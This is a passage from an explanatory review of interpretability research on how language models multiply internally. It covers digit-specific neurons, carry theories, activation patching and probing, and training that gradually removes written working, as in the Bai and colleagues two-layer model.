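The swaps were fairly specific. For addition in Llama 3 8B, replacing the hundreds group raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23% to 45.79%, and no other combination of digits from the two results gained more than about 5 percentage points. But replacing the units group often changed the tens digit too. In Llama 3 70B, the swaps failed most of the time, so that model may also compute the digits in other ways.

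In a separate experiment, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether these groups also handle carries. They ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12. If the group passed on the carry, the answer would be 582. If it controlled only the units digit, the answer would be 572. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582, which suggests that the model handles carries somewhere else.

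Baeumel and colleagues did not test multiplication, which they leave to future work. A group of neurons for the units digit could work in much the same way for 3 × 7 as for 7 + 1. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the tens digit depends on the tens digit of each number and a carry of at most 1. In a product, it depends on all four digits, and the carry from the units can be as large as 8. Neurons for the tens digit therefore could not work independently of the units digits in multiplication, although they largely do in addition.

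Models that write one digit at a time may also have difficulty looking ahead for carries. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B just before it wrote the first digit of a sum. They found a large group for the hundreds, a group for the tens that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the model looks only one digit ahead to check for a carry.

In multiplication, looking one digit ahead often isn't enough. For 19 × 16, the tens digits multiply to 1 hundred, and the tens column contains 1 × 6 + 9 × 1 = 15. Without the units, the first digit would be 2. But 9 × 6 = 54 carries 5 into the tens column, making 20, so the answer is 304.

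### Are the simple rules fragments of digit circuits?

Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that the heuristic neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues may be parts of these digit circuits. A neuron that activates for results between 200 and 290 may be responding to the hundreds digit. A neuron that activates for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be responding to the units digit, which must be 4 or 9.

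To explore this, the researchers plotted the activations of the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B, for a total of up to 600 neurons. Many had recognizable patterns that matched their digit group. One neuron in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. But the researchers judged the plots by eye and did not report how many neurons fit. They also looked only at these digit-sensitive neurons, where such patterns were most likely to appear. They describe the results as preliminary.

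Circuits that each handle one digit could plausibly explain addition, but they cannot account for every multiplication neuron. One neuron favors multiples of 13, and no single digit shows whether a number is divisible by 13. Another favors results between 150 and 180, which would need both the hundreds and the tens digit. Some of the simple rules may be parts of digit circuits, but others seem to apply to the whole number.

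### Noisy carries

Addition errors have also led to a theory of how models carry. Wen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model estimates how much each column receives from the columns to its right, and then rounds the estimate down to a whole number. Bolton and colleagues, who tested this theory on multiplication, give the formula for the quantity that the model would estimate, the carry potential:

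Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, before any carries, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on.

For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the carry potential is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry. For 36 + 54, the carry potential is exactly 1, so an estimate that is slightly too low gives a carry of 0 and the answer 80 instead of 90. Errors should therefore be common when the carry potential is near a whole number and rare otherwise, and the wrong digit should be off by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in sums of ten-digit numbers.

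The formula also works for the columns of a long multiplication. In 23 × 17, the carry potential for the tens is 21/10 = 2.1, and for the hundreds it is 17/10 + 21/100 = 1.91. Both are close to 2. If noise pushed the first below 2, the model would answer 381 instead of 391, and if it pushed the second above 2, the model would answer 491.

Bolton and colleagues fitted the theory to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on all 8,100 two-digit pairs. It fit worse than a flat line at the average error rate, with an R² of −1.74, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is equivalent to the flat line. The errors did not cluster near whole numbers.

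They suggest two reasons. The model has to calculate and add several partial products, so errors from different steps may blur the pattern. Carries are also much larger and more variable than when adding two numbers, where they never exceed 1. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162 and receives 8 from the units, which makes 170 and a carry of 17.

Problems with round numbers may also hide the pattern. The carry potential for the tens is a whole number whenever the product of the units digits ends in 0, which happens in 27% of two-digit pairs. In about 70% of those pairs, at least one factor ends in 0, as in 40 × 22. These problems are among the easiest, even though the theory predicts the most errors on them.

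Noisy carries could account for only a small share of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits, which are rarely off by one. The model might still carry but make more mistakes elsewhere in the calculation. Noisy carries might better explain the errors in Satariyan and colleagues' small transformers, where most of the remaining errors were off by one.

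## Do partial products appear inside a model that answers at once?

The studies of addition don't show whether a model multiplying 23 by 17 ever forms the partial products 161 and 230. The most direct test so far seems to be the two-way training experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. It covered the standard partial products and the intermediate numbers of three other multiplication methods.

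| Method | Intermediate numbers for 23 × 17 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 17 = 34, 3 × 17 = 51, 1 × 23 = 23, 7 × 23 = 161 |
| Lattice | 20 × 10 = 200, 20 × 7 = 140, 3 × 10 = 30, 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Egyptian | 23 doubled repeatedly: 23, 46, 92, 184, 368 |
| Repeated addition | seventeen 23s added together, or twenty-three 17s |

The Egyptian method adds up the doublings it needs. Since 17 = 16 + 1, the answer is 368 + 23 = 391.

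The next table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | Trained on multiplication, tested on intermediate numbers: Gemma | Same: Llama | Trained on intermediate numbers, tested on multiplication: Gemma | Same: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.1 | +40.6 | −6.1 | −3.7 |
| Lattice | +6.8 | +40.8 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| Egyptian | +3.6 | +29.6 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| Repeated addition | −29.0 | −59.0 | −20.3 | −0.9 |

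The paper's text gives average gains of 17.45, 18.35 and 10.45 points for the first three methods, but averaging the figures above gives 22.35, 23.8 and 16.6. The paper does not explain the difference.

Deng and colleagues give two reasons for concluding that the models don't use partial products to multiply. First, a model would probably use only one method at a time, so it is odd that three improved together. Second, if a model used partial products, learning them should in turn help it multiply, but multiplication got worse in all eight cases.

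### Does the benefit have to go both ways?

The intermediate numbers in all three methods are themselves products, and some, such as 20 × 10 and 16 × 23, are two-digit problems of the kind the models trained on. A model that got better at multiplication by any method, including memorisation, would probably improve on all three lists, so it is not surprising that the three methods improved together. The gains are therefore not evidence that the models use partial products. A model can answer 161 when asked for 7 × 23 without forming that number when asked for 23 × 17.

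The losses are hard to interpret too. Both sums for repeated addition equal 391, the same as 23 × 17, yet after learning to multiply, the models got only about 5% of such sums right. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem can evidently make a model much worse at another, even when the answers are the same. Training on partial products may have damaged multiplication in the same way and hidden any benefit.

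Even without such damage, training on 7 × 23 might not help a model that uses partial products to solve 23 × 17. The training teaches it to output 161 as an answer. To use 161 as a partial product, the model would have to form it in a layer early enough for later layers to add 230, and nothing in the training rewards this. A model may also use a number internally that it cannot report, much as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the paths that researchers traced.

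If the researchers used their usual split of the data, they tested multiplication on only 810 problems, so Llama's drops of 0.2 and 0.9 points could easily be chance. The paper gives no error bars. The test is weak evidence about whether these fine-tuned models use partial products, and weaker evidence about ordinary pretrained models.

### When the factors reach the equals sign

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied where in GPT-J the calculation happens, which narrows down where a partial product could be. They gave the model questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?", with numbers and answers up to 300, and patched the activations of one attention or MLP layer at a time. At the last position in the prompt, patching had the largest effects in attention layers 11 to 18 and in the MLPs around layer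 20, out of 28 layers.

To find out which of these layers carried the result, they used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 had much less effect than before, as expected if they hold the result. The attention layers had about as much effect as before, so they probably bring in the numbers from the question.

In these same-answer pairs, the MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 14 to 18. These MLPs must represent something that can differ when the answer is the same, which could be the original numbers or, for multiplication, the partial products. For example, 12 × 15 and 10 × 18 both equal 180, but the first has partial products of 60 and 120, and the second has 80 and 100. Stolfo and colleagues did not test which the layers represent.

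Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted Llama 3 8B as much as they could without making it fail. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. After the first 15 layers, they replaced the state at each position with its average over many problems that have the same token there. The state at the 17 could therefore still represent 17, but it contained no information about the 23. They then let the last position read from the others only in layers 15 and 16, so it had to finish the calculation by itself in the remaining 15 layers.

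The restricted model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums and 71.0% of the multiplication problems that the full model could solve. The multiplication problems had factors up to 100 and answers below 1,000. Under the same restrictions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3% on multiplication. In both models, the restrictions lowered accuracy more on multiplication than on two-number addition, subtraction or division.

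Most of Llama 3 8B's correct multiplications therefore don't require the model to combine the factors before layer 15. Nor do they require work on the product at the position of the 17, although the model could start there because that position can read the 23. The other 29% depend on something the restrictions removed, perhaps an earlier start or more layers for moving information. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that multiplication needs many more attention heads than the other operations.

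### How many steps could fit

Mamidanna and colleagues tracked when the answer appears using the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer directly into scores for the next token. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was usually among the three highest-scoring tokens from about layer 24 on. They mostly analyzed sums of three numbers, but if multiplication has similar timing, the model has about eight layers to get from the factors to the product.

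That could be enough for long multiplication. The four digit products in 23 × 17 don't depend on one another, so a single layer could compute them all. The model would then have to add up each column, carry from the units to the tens, carry from the tens to the hundreds, and choose the token 391. These five steps have to happen in order. Partial products may take fewer steps, because the model could compute 161 and 230 at the same time and then add them. The Egyptian method takes four doublings and an addition. Adding seventeen 23s one after another takes 16 additions, which would not fit unless the model did several per layer.

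It is unclear how many layers each step takes. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J, the MLPs that combine the two numbers are spread over five layers. If adding 161 and 230 also took five layers, only about three of the eight layers would be left for the multiplications. But Llama 3 8B adds three numbers in the same eight layers, so it either does two additions in them or adds all three numbers at once.

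Theory does not rule out decomposition either. Pan and colleagues describe a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems whose number of steps grows with input length. Two-digit multiplication has a fixed input length, so the proof does not apply to it.

Other models may have fewer layers left for intermediate steps. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step sums of single-digit numbers and found that the tokens for those numbers still affected the answer until about layer 23 of 28. That leaves only about five layers after the model stops using those tokens. Merin points out that a model relying on a memorised table of answers could also use them this late.

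### Looking for 161

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no probing or patching study that looks for 161, 230 or the digit products inside a pretrained model as it multiplies. The search did not cover forum posts or the kind of tracing that Anthropic used for 36 + 59, so such a study may exist. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model forms 9 as an intermediate result when it completes "2 + 3 * 3 =". Because 9 is the whole product of 3 and 3, finding it would show that the model multiplies before it adds, but not how it multiplies.

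Pretrained models can form and use an intermediate result that they never write. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the position of the city's name, he replaced the part of the activations that represented the country with the part for another country. The model then gave the other country's capital in 79% of cases. At the last position in the prompt, a simple readout could identify the country at least 92% of the time, but replacing it there had no effect. A partial product such as 161 could likewise be readable at a position where replacing it would not change the model's answer.

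The same model did not seem to do this with small sums in which one equation defines b, such as b = 2 + 3, and another defines the answer, such as a = 1 + b. Merin replaced the activations at all five positions between the equation for b and the position just before the answer. If the model had computed b and carried it forward, its answer should have changed to match the new b. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% when he replaced the activations at one of the digits in the equation for b. In pairs with different final answers, the model switched to the other answer about 8% of the time, so a weak signal that depends on b may reach the answer. The model could also compute b at the last position, where this test would miss it.

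A probe for partial products has a further problem. The first factor times the units digit of the second can be approximated with no multiplication of the two at all:

4.5 × (first factor) + 54.5 × (units digit) − 245.25

For 23 and 7, the formula gives about 240 instead of 161, but across all two-digit problems it accounts for 87% of the variation in this partial product. A linear probe could therefore score an R² of 0.87 even if the model had only copied the two inputs to the equals sign. Merin recommends comparing every probe's score with what copies of the inputs alone would allow. A probe would be evidence that the model computed 161 only if it scored clearly above 0.87 and the full answer were ruled out as the source of that score.

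Merin's results also show that probes can miss information that is present in the model. In word problems, ordinary probes identified a digit copied from the question at most 52% of the time, even after training on 45,000 questions, but comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that the information was there. Probes should miss less in bare problems such as "23 × 17 =", since an ordinary probe could identify both numbers in bare additions at least 96% of the time. But those numbers were copied from the question, and a partial product that the model has to compute, such as 23 × 7 = 161, might be harder to identify.

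### Changing 161 to 171

If a model gets its answer by adding the partial products 161 and 230, changing its internal 161 to 171 should change the answer from 391 to 401. If it does not use that partial product, the answer should stay at 391.

Changing a partial product in written working takes one edit. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), for example, describes changing one by up to 9. Inside a model, researchers first have to find the activations that represent 161. In Llama 3 8B, they could start with the activations at the equals sign between about layers 15 and 24. They could run the model on thousands of problems, group the problems by partial product, and find the directions in which the groups' average activations differ. They would then remove the directions that represent the factors or the full answer.

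The replacement could come from a run on 19 × 29, in which the partial product for the units digit is 19 × 9 = 171. The model's answer would then depend on what the replaced activations represent:

| What the replacement changes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Partial product: 161 becomes 171 | 171 + 230 = 401 |
| Digit product: 3 × 7 = 21 becomes 9 × 9 = 81 | 200 + 170 + 81 = 451 |
| Digit product: 2 × 7 = 14 becomes 1 × 9 = 9 | 200 + 120 + 21 = 341 |
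| First factor: 23 becomes 19 | 19 × 17 = 323 |
| Second factor: 17 becomes 29 | 23 × 29 = 667 |
| Full answer | 551 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 391 |

All of these answers are single tokens in Llama 3, so one forward pass is enough to distinguish them.

A single answer of 401 would not prove much, because it is also the most likely mistake for a model that combines a size estimate with the final digit. Anything that pushed the estimate slightly too high could produce it. Changing 161 to 174, taken from a run on 58 × 13, would be a better test, because the predicted answer, 404, has a different final digit and is hard to reach by accident. The researchers would need to repeat this for many problems and compare the results with those from replacements along random directions.

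Pairs of problems with the same answer would provide another check. For example, 24 × 16 and 32 × 12 both equal 384. If the researchers replace the partial product 24 × 6 = 144 with 32 × 2 = 64, a model that adds partial products should answer 64 + 240 = 304. If they copy the full answer by mistake, the model will still answer 384. Merin used pairs like this for the small sums.

A similar experiment has worked in a model trained only to multiply. When Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activations that held the carry into the thousands column, the thousands digit changed by the predicted amount in 95–100% of cases, however much the new carry differed from the original. For the next three columns, the replacement had only part of the predicted effect.

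If a pretrained model still answered 391, it might have a second copy of 161 or add 340 and 51 instead, so the researchers should also try changing 51 to 61. Removing the directions that represent the factors could also remove most of the signal, since copies of the factors account for so much of the variation in the partial product. In some of Merin's tests, this removal left too little signal for the method to be reliable.

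The edit might also fail. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, an informal account of experiments on a Llama model, reports that readouts could recover the operation and the numbers in a problem from the model's activations. But writing a corrected answer into the activations worked no better than raising the score of the right output token, and it disrupted the rest of the output more. An unchanged 391 would therefore be convincing only if the same technique, applied in the same layers at a similar strength, could change a number the model is known to use.

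## Can a model be trained to carry out the partial-product method internally?

Researchers looking for a partial product such as 161 inside a pretrained model don't know whether it is there. One way to address this is to train a model on multiplications with the working written out, remove the working, and then examine how the model multiplies without it.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* introduced this approach with three networks. A teacher learns to write out the partial products and running totals before the answer. A student learns to answer from the teacher's activations, using one from each layer. An emulator learns to predict those activations from the problem alone. Together, the emulator and the student can then answer without the teacher and without writing any steps. For GPT-2 Medium, the method raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from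 2% to 96%.

The last stage of training rewards only correct answers, so according to the paper, the model's internal reasoning may drift away from the teacher's. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model still forms partial products.

### Taking the steps away

Yuntian Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, needed only one network. Their training text gives every number with its units digit first, which is the order in which carries arise. For 12 × 34, the working is 84 + 063 (48 + 360 backwards) and the answer is 804 (408 backwards). In the same format, 23 × 17 would go through these stages:

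| Tokens removed | Working that the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 6 1 + 0 3 2 | 1 9 3 |
| 1 | 6 1 + 0 3 2 | 1 9 3 |
| 3 | + 0 3 2 | 1 9 3 |
| 4 | 0 3 2 | 1 9 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 9 3 |
| 7 | none | 1 9 3 |

The model first learns to write out all of the working. Training then removes eight tokens from the left of the working on each pass through the training data (an epoch), and the model keeps learning from the rest. Once 161 is gone, the model has to get the answer right without writing that number, but it can still write 230. A four-digit problem has 46 tokens of working, so all of it is gone after about six epochs. From then on, the training text contains only problems and answers, as in ordinary training.

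| GPT-2 Small, accuracy | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no steps | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Writing out the steps for a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, but GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so it cannot be doing the work of just one written token in each layer. With 11-digit numbers, the model could no longer solve the problems without writing out at least some of the steps.

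The method is fragile. After each removal, Yuntian Deng and colleagues had to reset the statistics about earlier training kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. They also removed extra tokens about 2% of the time to prepare the model for the next stage. In a test with seven-digit numbers, accuracy collapsed and did not fully recover when they left out either measure, or when they removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8. Removing tokens from the right instead of the left also worked much worse. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and must be computed in few positions. With nine-digit numbers, one run succeeded and another failed, though only their random seeds differed.

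### A two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers

In 2025, Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues examined a small transformer they had trained this way from scratch, so it started with no knowledge of arithmetic. It had two layers with four attention heads each, the simplest design in which gradual removal worked and ordinary training failed.

The 80,800 training problems multiplied two four-digit numbers, again with the units first. For 8,331 × 5,015, the working consists of these numbers:

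- 8,331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8,331 × 10 = 83,310, which makes a running total of 124,965
- a row of zeros for the 0 in 5,015, which leaves the total unchanged
- 8,331 × 5,000 = 41,655,000

The answer is 41,779,965. The researchers removed eight tokens of working per epoch, and training converged after 13 epochs.

| Training method | Layers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps removed gradually | 2 | 100% |
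| Ordinary training | 2 | about 1% |
| Ordinary training | 12 | about 1% |

The training problems cover only 0.1% of the 81 million ordered pairs, so memorised answers cannot explain the model's 100% accuracy on problems that were not in its training data. The models with ordinary training still got about 80% of individual digits right, or more than six of the eight in an average answer, but nearly every answer contained at least one mistake.

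### Storing digit products and reading them back

The successful model splits the work between its two layers. In the first layer, an attention head at a given position attends mainly to two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at that position. In the second layer, the position about to produce an answer digit reads from the positions that hold the products it needs. The storage positions come after the digits they use, so they can include the later digits of the second factor, the markers before the answer, and answer digits the model has already written.

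The links for one answer digit form a tree that runs from the answer digit to several storage positions, and from each of those to a pair of input digits. Bai and colleagues describe the whole structure as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops.

As a hypothetical example, a two-digit model could get the tens digit of 23 × 17 in the same way, though Bai and colleagues did not observe this circuit. The model reads each number units digit first, so its input is 3, 2, 7, 1 and then a marker.

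1. In the first layer, the position of the 7 combines 3 and 7 and stores 21. The position of the 1 combines 3 and 1 and stores 3. The marker combines 2 and 7 and stores 14.
2. At the marker, the second layer reads the 21, and the model writes its last digit, 1, as the units digit of the answer.
3. At the position of this new 1, the second layer reads all three stored products. The carry is (21 − 1) / 10 = 2, so the column total is 14 + 3 + 2 = 19, and the model writes 9.

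The hundreds digit then needs 2 × 1 = 2 and the carry of 1 from the 19, which gives 3.

The model decomposes the problem, but differently from the training text. For 23 × 17, the written steps would be the partial products 161 and 230. The model instead multiplies individual digits and groups the results by the column of the answer they belong to, so neither 161 nor 230 has to appear anywhere. The written steps evidently helped the model learn to multiply without determining how it would do so internally, as the 2023 paper had anticipated.

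### The evidence for the mechanism

Long multiplication gives each answer digit a running sum, the total of its column including the carry. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors and column 0 is the units, the running sum for column k is

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + ⌊ĉₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and there is no carry into column 0. The answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ. For 23 × 17, the running sums are 21, 19 and 3.

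Bai and colleagues first used logit attribution, which measures how strongly each digit of the factors affects the model's scores for each digit of the answer. In correct multiplication, each answer digit depends on every input digit used in the products for its own column and the columns to its right. The successful model had these dependencies, but the ordinary one lacked some. The test is useful for detecting failure, because a model that doesn't use a necessary digit cannot be multiplying correctly. It is weaker evidence of the successful model's method, because any model that always gives the right answer must depend on the same digits.

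They then trained linear probes to read the running sums from the activations. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, an account of the work for general readers, reports that the probes succeeded on the model trained by gradual removal and failed on the ordinary one. This is some evidence that the probes were not doing the arithmetic themselves, since both models receive the same digits and a probe that needed only copies of them should have worked on both.

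Being able to read out a running sum doesn't show how the model computed it. The evidence that the model stores digit products comes mainly from attention patterns, which show the positions each head reads from, and from the geometry of what the heads write. A more direct test would be to replace a stored product, such as 21, with another digit product and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

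### What a stored product looks like

An attention head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent them. Bai and colleagues found that the outputs of heads that handle pairs of digits form a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from another.

Adding the vectors for two digits can give each pair of digits its own location. The addition does not multiply the digits, but later parts of the model can map the location for 3 and 7 to 21. Whether different pairs get different locations depends on how the model represents the digits. If the digits were evenly spaced along a straight line and the head attended to both equally, 3 and 7 would land in the same place as 4 and 6, because both pairs add up to 10, even though their products are 21 and 24.

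A dial with ten positions does better. The sum of two arrows on it identifies the pair of digits, unless the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. For example, the arrows for 2 and 7 cancel, as do those for 3 and 8, though the products are 14 and 24. A second dial with five positions separates these pairs, because 2 and 7 both sit at position 2 and 3 and 8 both sit at position 3. With the two dials together, each of the 55 possible pairs has its own location, ignoring order, which doesn't affect the product.

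The model represents digits roughly this way, with Fourier features similar to those in pretrained models. Bai and colleagues described each digit by six numbers: a constant, two coordinates on each of the two dials, and one for whether the digit is odd or even. The five-position dial and the odd–even coordinate together place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism.

This description fits the digit embeddings (the vectors the model starts with) with a median R² of 0.84. The fit is 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the final state. Because the description uses six numbers for ten digits, even random values would average an R² of about 0.56. The embeddings therefore fit only moderately better than chance, while the final state fits far better. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding two more dials, but this means little because the description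 then has ten independent numbers and could fit any arrangement of ten digits.

### Why ordinary training gets stuck

The ordinary models learned the digits at the ends of the answer, but the error on the middle digits never fell. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves. Training the two-layer model for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference. The 12-layer model also failed to learn the middle digits and never received useful training signals for them.

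*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which transformers multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. They learn the answer's digits semi-independently and learn the first and last fastest, because the last digit requires no carry and the first is only a carry.

In four-digit multiplication, a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many digit products. The hundred-thousands digit, for example, depends on 15 of the 16. Until a model has learned to use most of these products, the digit remains nearly unpredictable, and using one more barely helps. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but here hardly any adjustment does. Removing the written steps gradually avoids this problem because the model learns to form and combine the products while they are still in the text, where each has its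 own training target.

Researchers have studied this difficulty more precisely in parity problems. A model is given a string of bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Even if all but one of the bits in those positions are known, odd and even are still equally likely. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that standard training methods cannot learn such problems efficiently from answers alone.

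The paper then proves that a version of gradual removal can train a model to compute parity internally. With eight relevant bits, the full working gives the parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and then the answer. Each stage of training removes one level of this working and moves it into one layer of the model. The number of stages is the base-2 logarithm of the number of relevant bits, so eight bits need three stages. This is the first theoretical analysis of implicit chain of thought, but it covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and a fixed MLP. It also concerns parity rather than multiplication, which would require the model to learn single-digit products and carries as well.

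### Teaching the running sum directly

If ordinary training fails because the model doesn't learn the long-range dependencies, adding a training objective that encourages it to learn them should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues tested this by attaching a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and training it to predict the running sum for each answer digit. For 23 × 17, the model would have to produce 21, 19 and 3 at these readouts while writing 1, 9 and 3 as its answer. The training text still contained no intermediate steps.

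The quantity that training minimizes becomes

L = L_text + λ × ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

where L_text is the usual error in predicting the next token, zₖʰ is the prediction of head h for column k, and λ sets the weight of the new objective. The fractions average over the two heads and the eight columns.

With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy on four-digit multiplication. It learned the units, tens and highest digits first, then worked inwards and learned the hundred-thousands digit last. Its first layer formed a similar tree of digit pairs. It also developed a head that attends at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit. The model trained by gradual removal did not show such a head.

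This result is good evidence for the diagnosis, since the researchers changed what training rewarded and not the size of the model or its input. However, they also calculated the running sums, which are intermediate results of long multiplication, and supplied them as targets, so the result does not show that the model discovered the algorithm unaided. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is specific to multiplication.

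*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar effect for parity. Models that wrote no steps but were trained on running intermediate targets solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. The other three runs stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Intermediate targets make it much easier for training to find such a method, but do not guarantee that it will.

### Does more scale help?

The UChicago Data Science Institute says that a model without a way to store and retrieve intermediate results will keep failing, however large it is or however long it trains. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they only compared models with two and twelve layers, using one training set and one format.

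Other ordinary training runs have done better. In experiments by Yuntian Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, reached 29% on four-digit problems. It was already pretrained and had ten times as many training problems. Deng and colleagues also list results for MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic with both shorter and longer numbers. Its accuracy rose from 80% with 100 million parameters to 95% with 2 billion. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on four-digit problems without written steps. This is evidence against a general barrier, though the model's training data are not public.

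However, small models often fail to multiply without written steps. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) tested three ways of marking digit positions. Without written steps, models using any of the three failed to learn multiplication well, even for numbers of the lengths used in training. One of these methods, which gives related digits the same position label, had worked in earlier research when the second factor had only two digits. In that research, models trained with first factors of up to 40 digits could handle first factors of 100 digits or more.

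The design of the network and the choice of training examples also matter. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) tested transformers that run the same layers repeatedly and label each digit by its place in the number. It reports near-perfect multiplication on lengths seen in training. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) made a third of the training problems multiplications by a single digit, which improved accuracy somewhat on harder problems. A model can benefit from these easier problems only if it connects, for example, 23 × 7 with 23 × 17. The same study therefore tried examples that make the connection explicit by showing multiplication by a single digit as the first step of the longer problem.

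### Two challenges from 2026

Satariyan and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit multiplication with spaces between the digits, and the models learned it without any intermediate targets. The models wrote their answers from left to right, so they could not use lower digits they had already written to work out a carry. The best run reached 89%, and two others reached 80% and 78%.

At the space before each answer digit, the model represented the incoming carry as a position on a ring. After the fourth of the six layers, the points for the thousands column lay around the ring in order of their carry, from 0 to 30. By the last layer, they had regrouped by the digit the model was about to write. The carry into the ten-thousands digit appeared first at the space before the hundred-thousands digit, which also depends on it, and only later at the space before the ten-thousands digit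 itself.

The model therefore learned to carry internally without being taught the steps. But Satariyan and colleagues chose training problems so that long chains of carries were well represented, and they used about twelve times as many problems as Bai and colleagues. They ran the version without spaces only once and have not yet separated the possible reasons spaces help. Spaces may help by giving the model extra positions for computation, which would suit a store-and-retrieve method.

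In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that long multiplication consists of local steps, and that long-range dependencies arise only because researchers write the factors as a line of digits and give them to a transformer. He instead arranges two binary numbers in a grid where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. A network with only 321 parameters repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbors, moving the products into their columns and passing on the carries.

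This network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Small transformers given the same grid learned each single update perfectly but failed when they had to apply the updates one after another to larger grids.

Wei reasonably argues that multiplication is not hard in itself. But his grid already contains every digit product, so the network never has to form one, and he trained it on the correct result of each step. The network can also run for as many steps as the numbers require, about 4,100 for the longest numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers per token. His result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' findings on transformers, and is another example of a network learning multiplication readily once it has the intermediate results.

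### What carries over to 23 × 17

Bai and colleagues show that a transformer can hold digit products internally and use them to multiply. However, they built their model to find out what training can produce, and it differs from an ordinary language model in almost every relevant way. It has two layers, takes each digit as a separate token, writes the units digit first and was trained only on four-digit multiplication.

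The failure of ordinary training also doesn't transfer easily to two-digit problems, where no digit of the answer depends on more than four digit products. The tens digit of 23 × 17, for example, depends on only three. Small models trained on answers alone have reached 73% and 75% accuracy on two-digit problems, or on problems with products in the same range, although memorisation may have contributed.

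A pretrained model could have been exposed to something like gradual removal by accident, since ordinary text includes multiplications with full working, with a few steps and with none. But the same mechanism would be harder for Llama 3 to use. It reads 23 and 17 as one token each, so the 2 and the 3 have no separate positions. It also has to produce all of 391 at once, so it can't work out the carry from a units digit it has already written.

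The model could still store a product such as 23 × 7 at the position of the 17, but the restricted version of Llama 3 8B that Mamidanna and colleagues tested solved most of its small multiplications without storing a product there. If the model computes 161 (23 × 7) or 21 (3 × 7) at all, it can do so at the equals sign.

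## When a model writes out partial products, does its answer come from them?

When a model writes out long multiplication for 23 × 17, the partial products 161 and 230 appear in the text, where researchers can change them without searching the model's activations. But the model can still read the original question, so it may get 391 directly from 23 and 17, as it does when it answers at once. The answer would then not depend on the partial products, even if they were correct.

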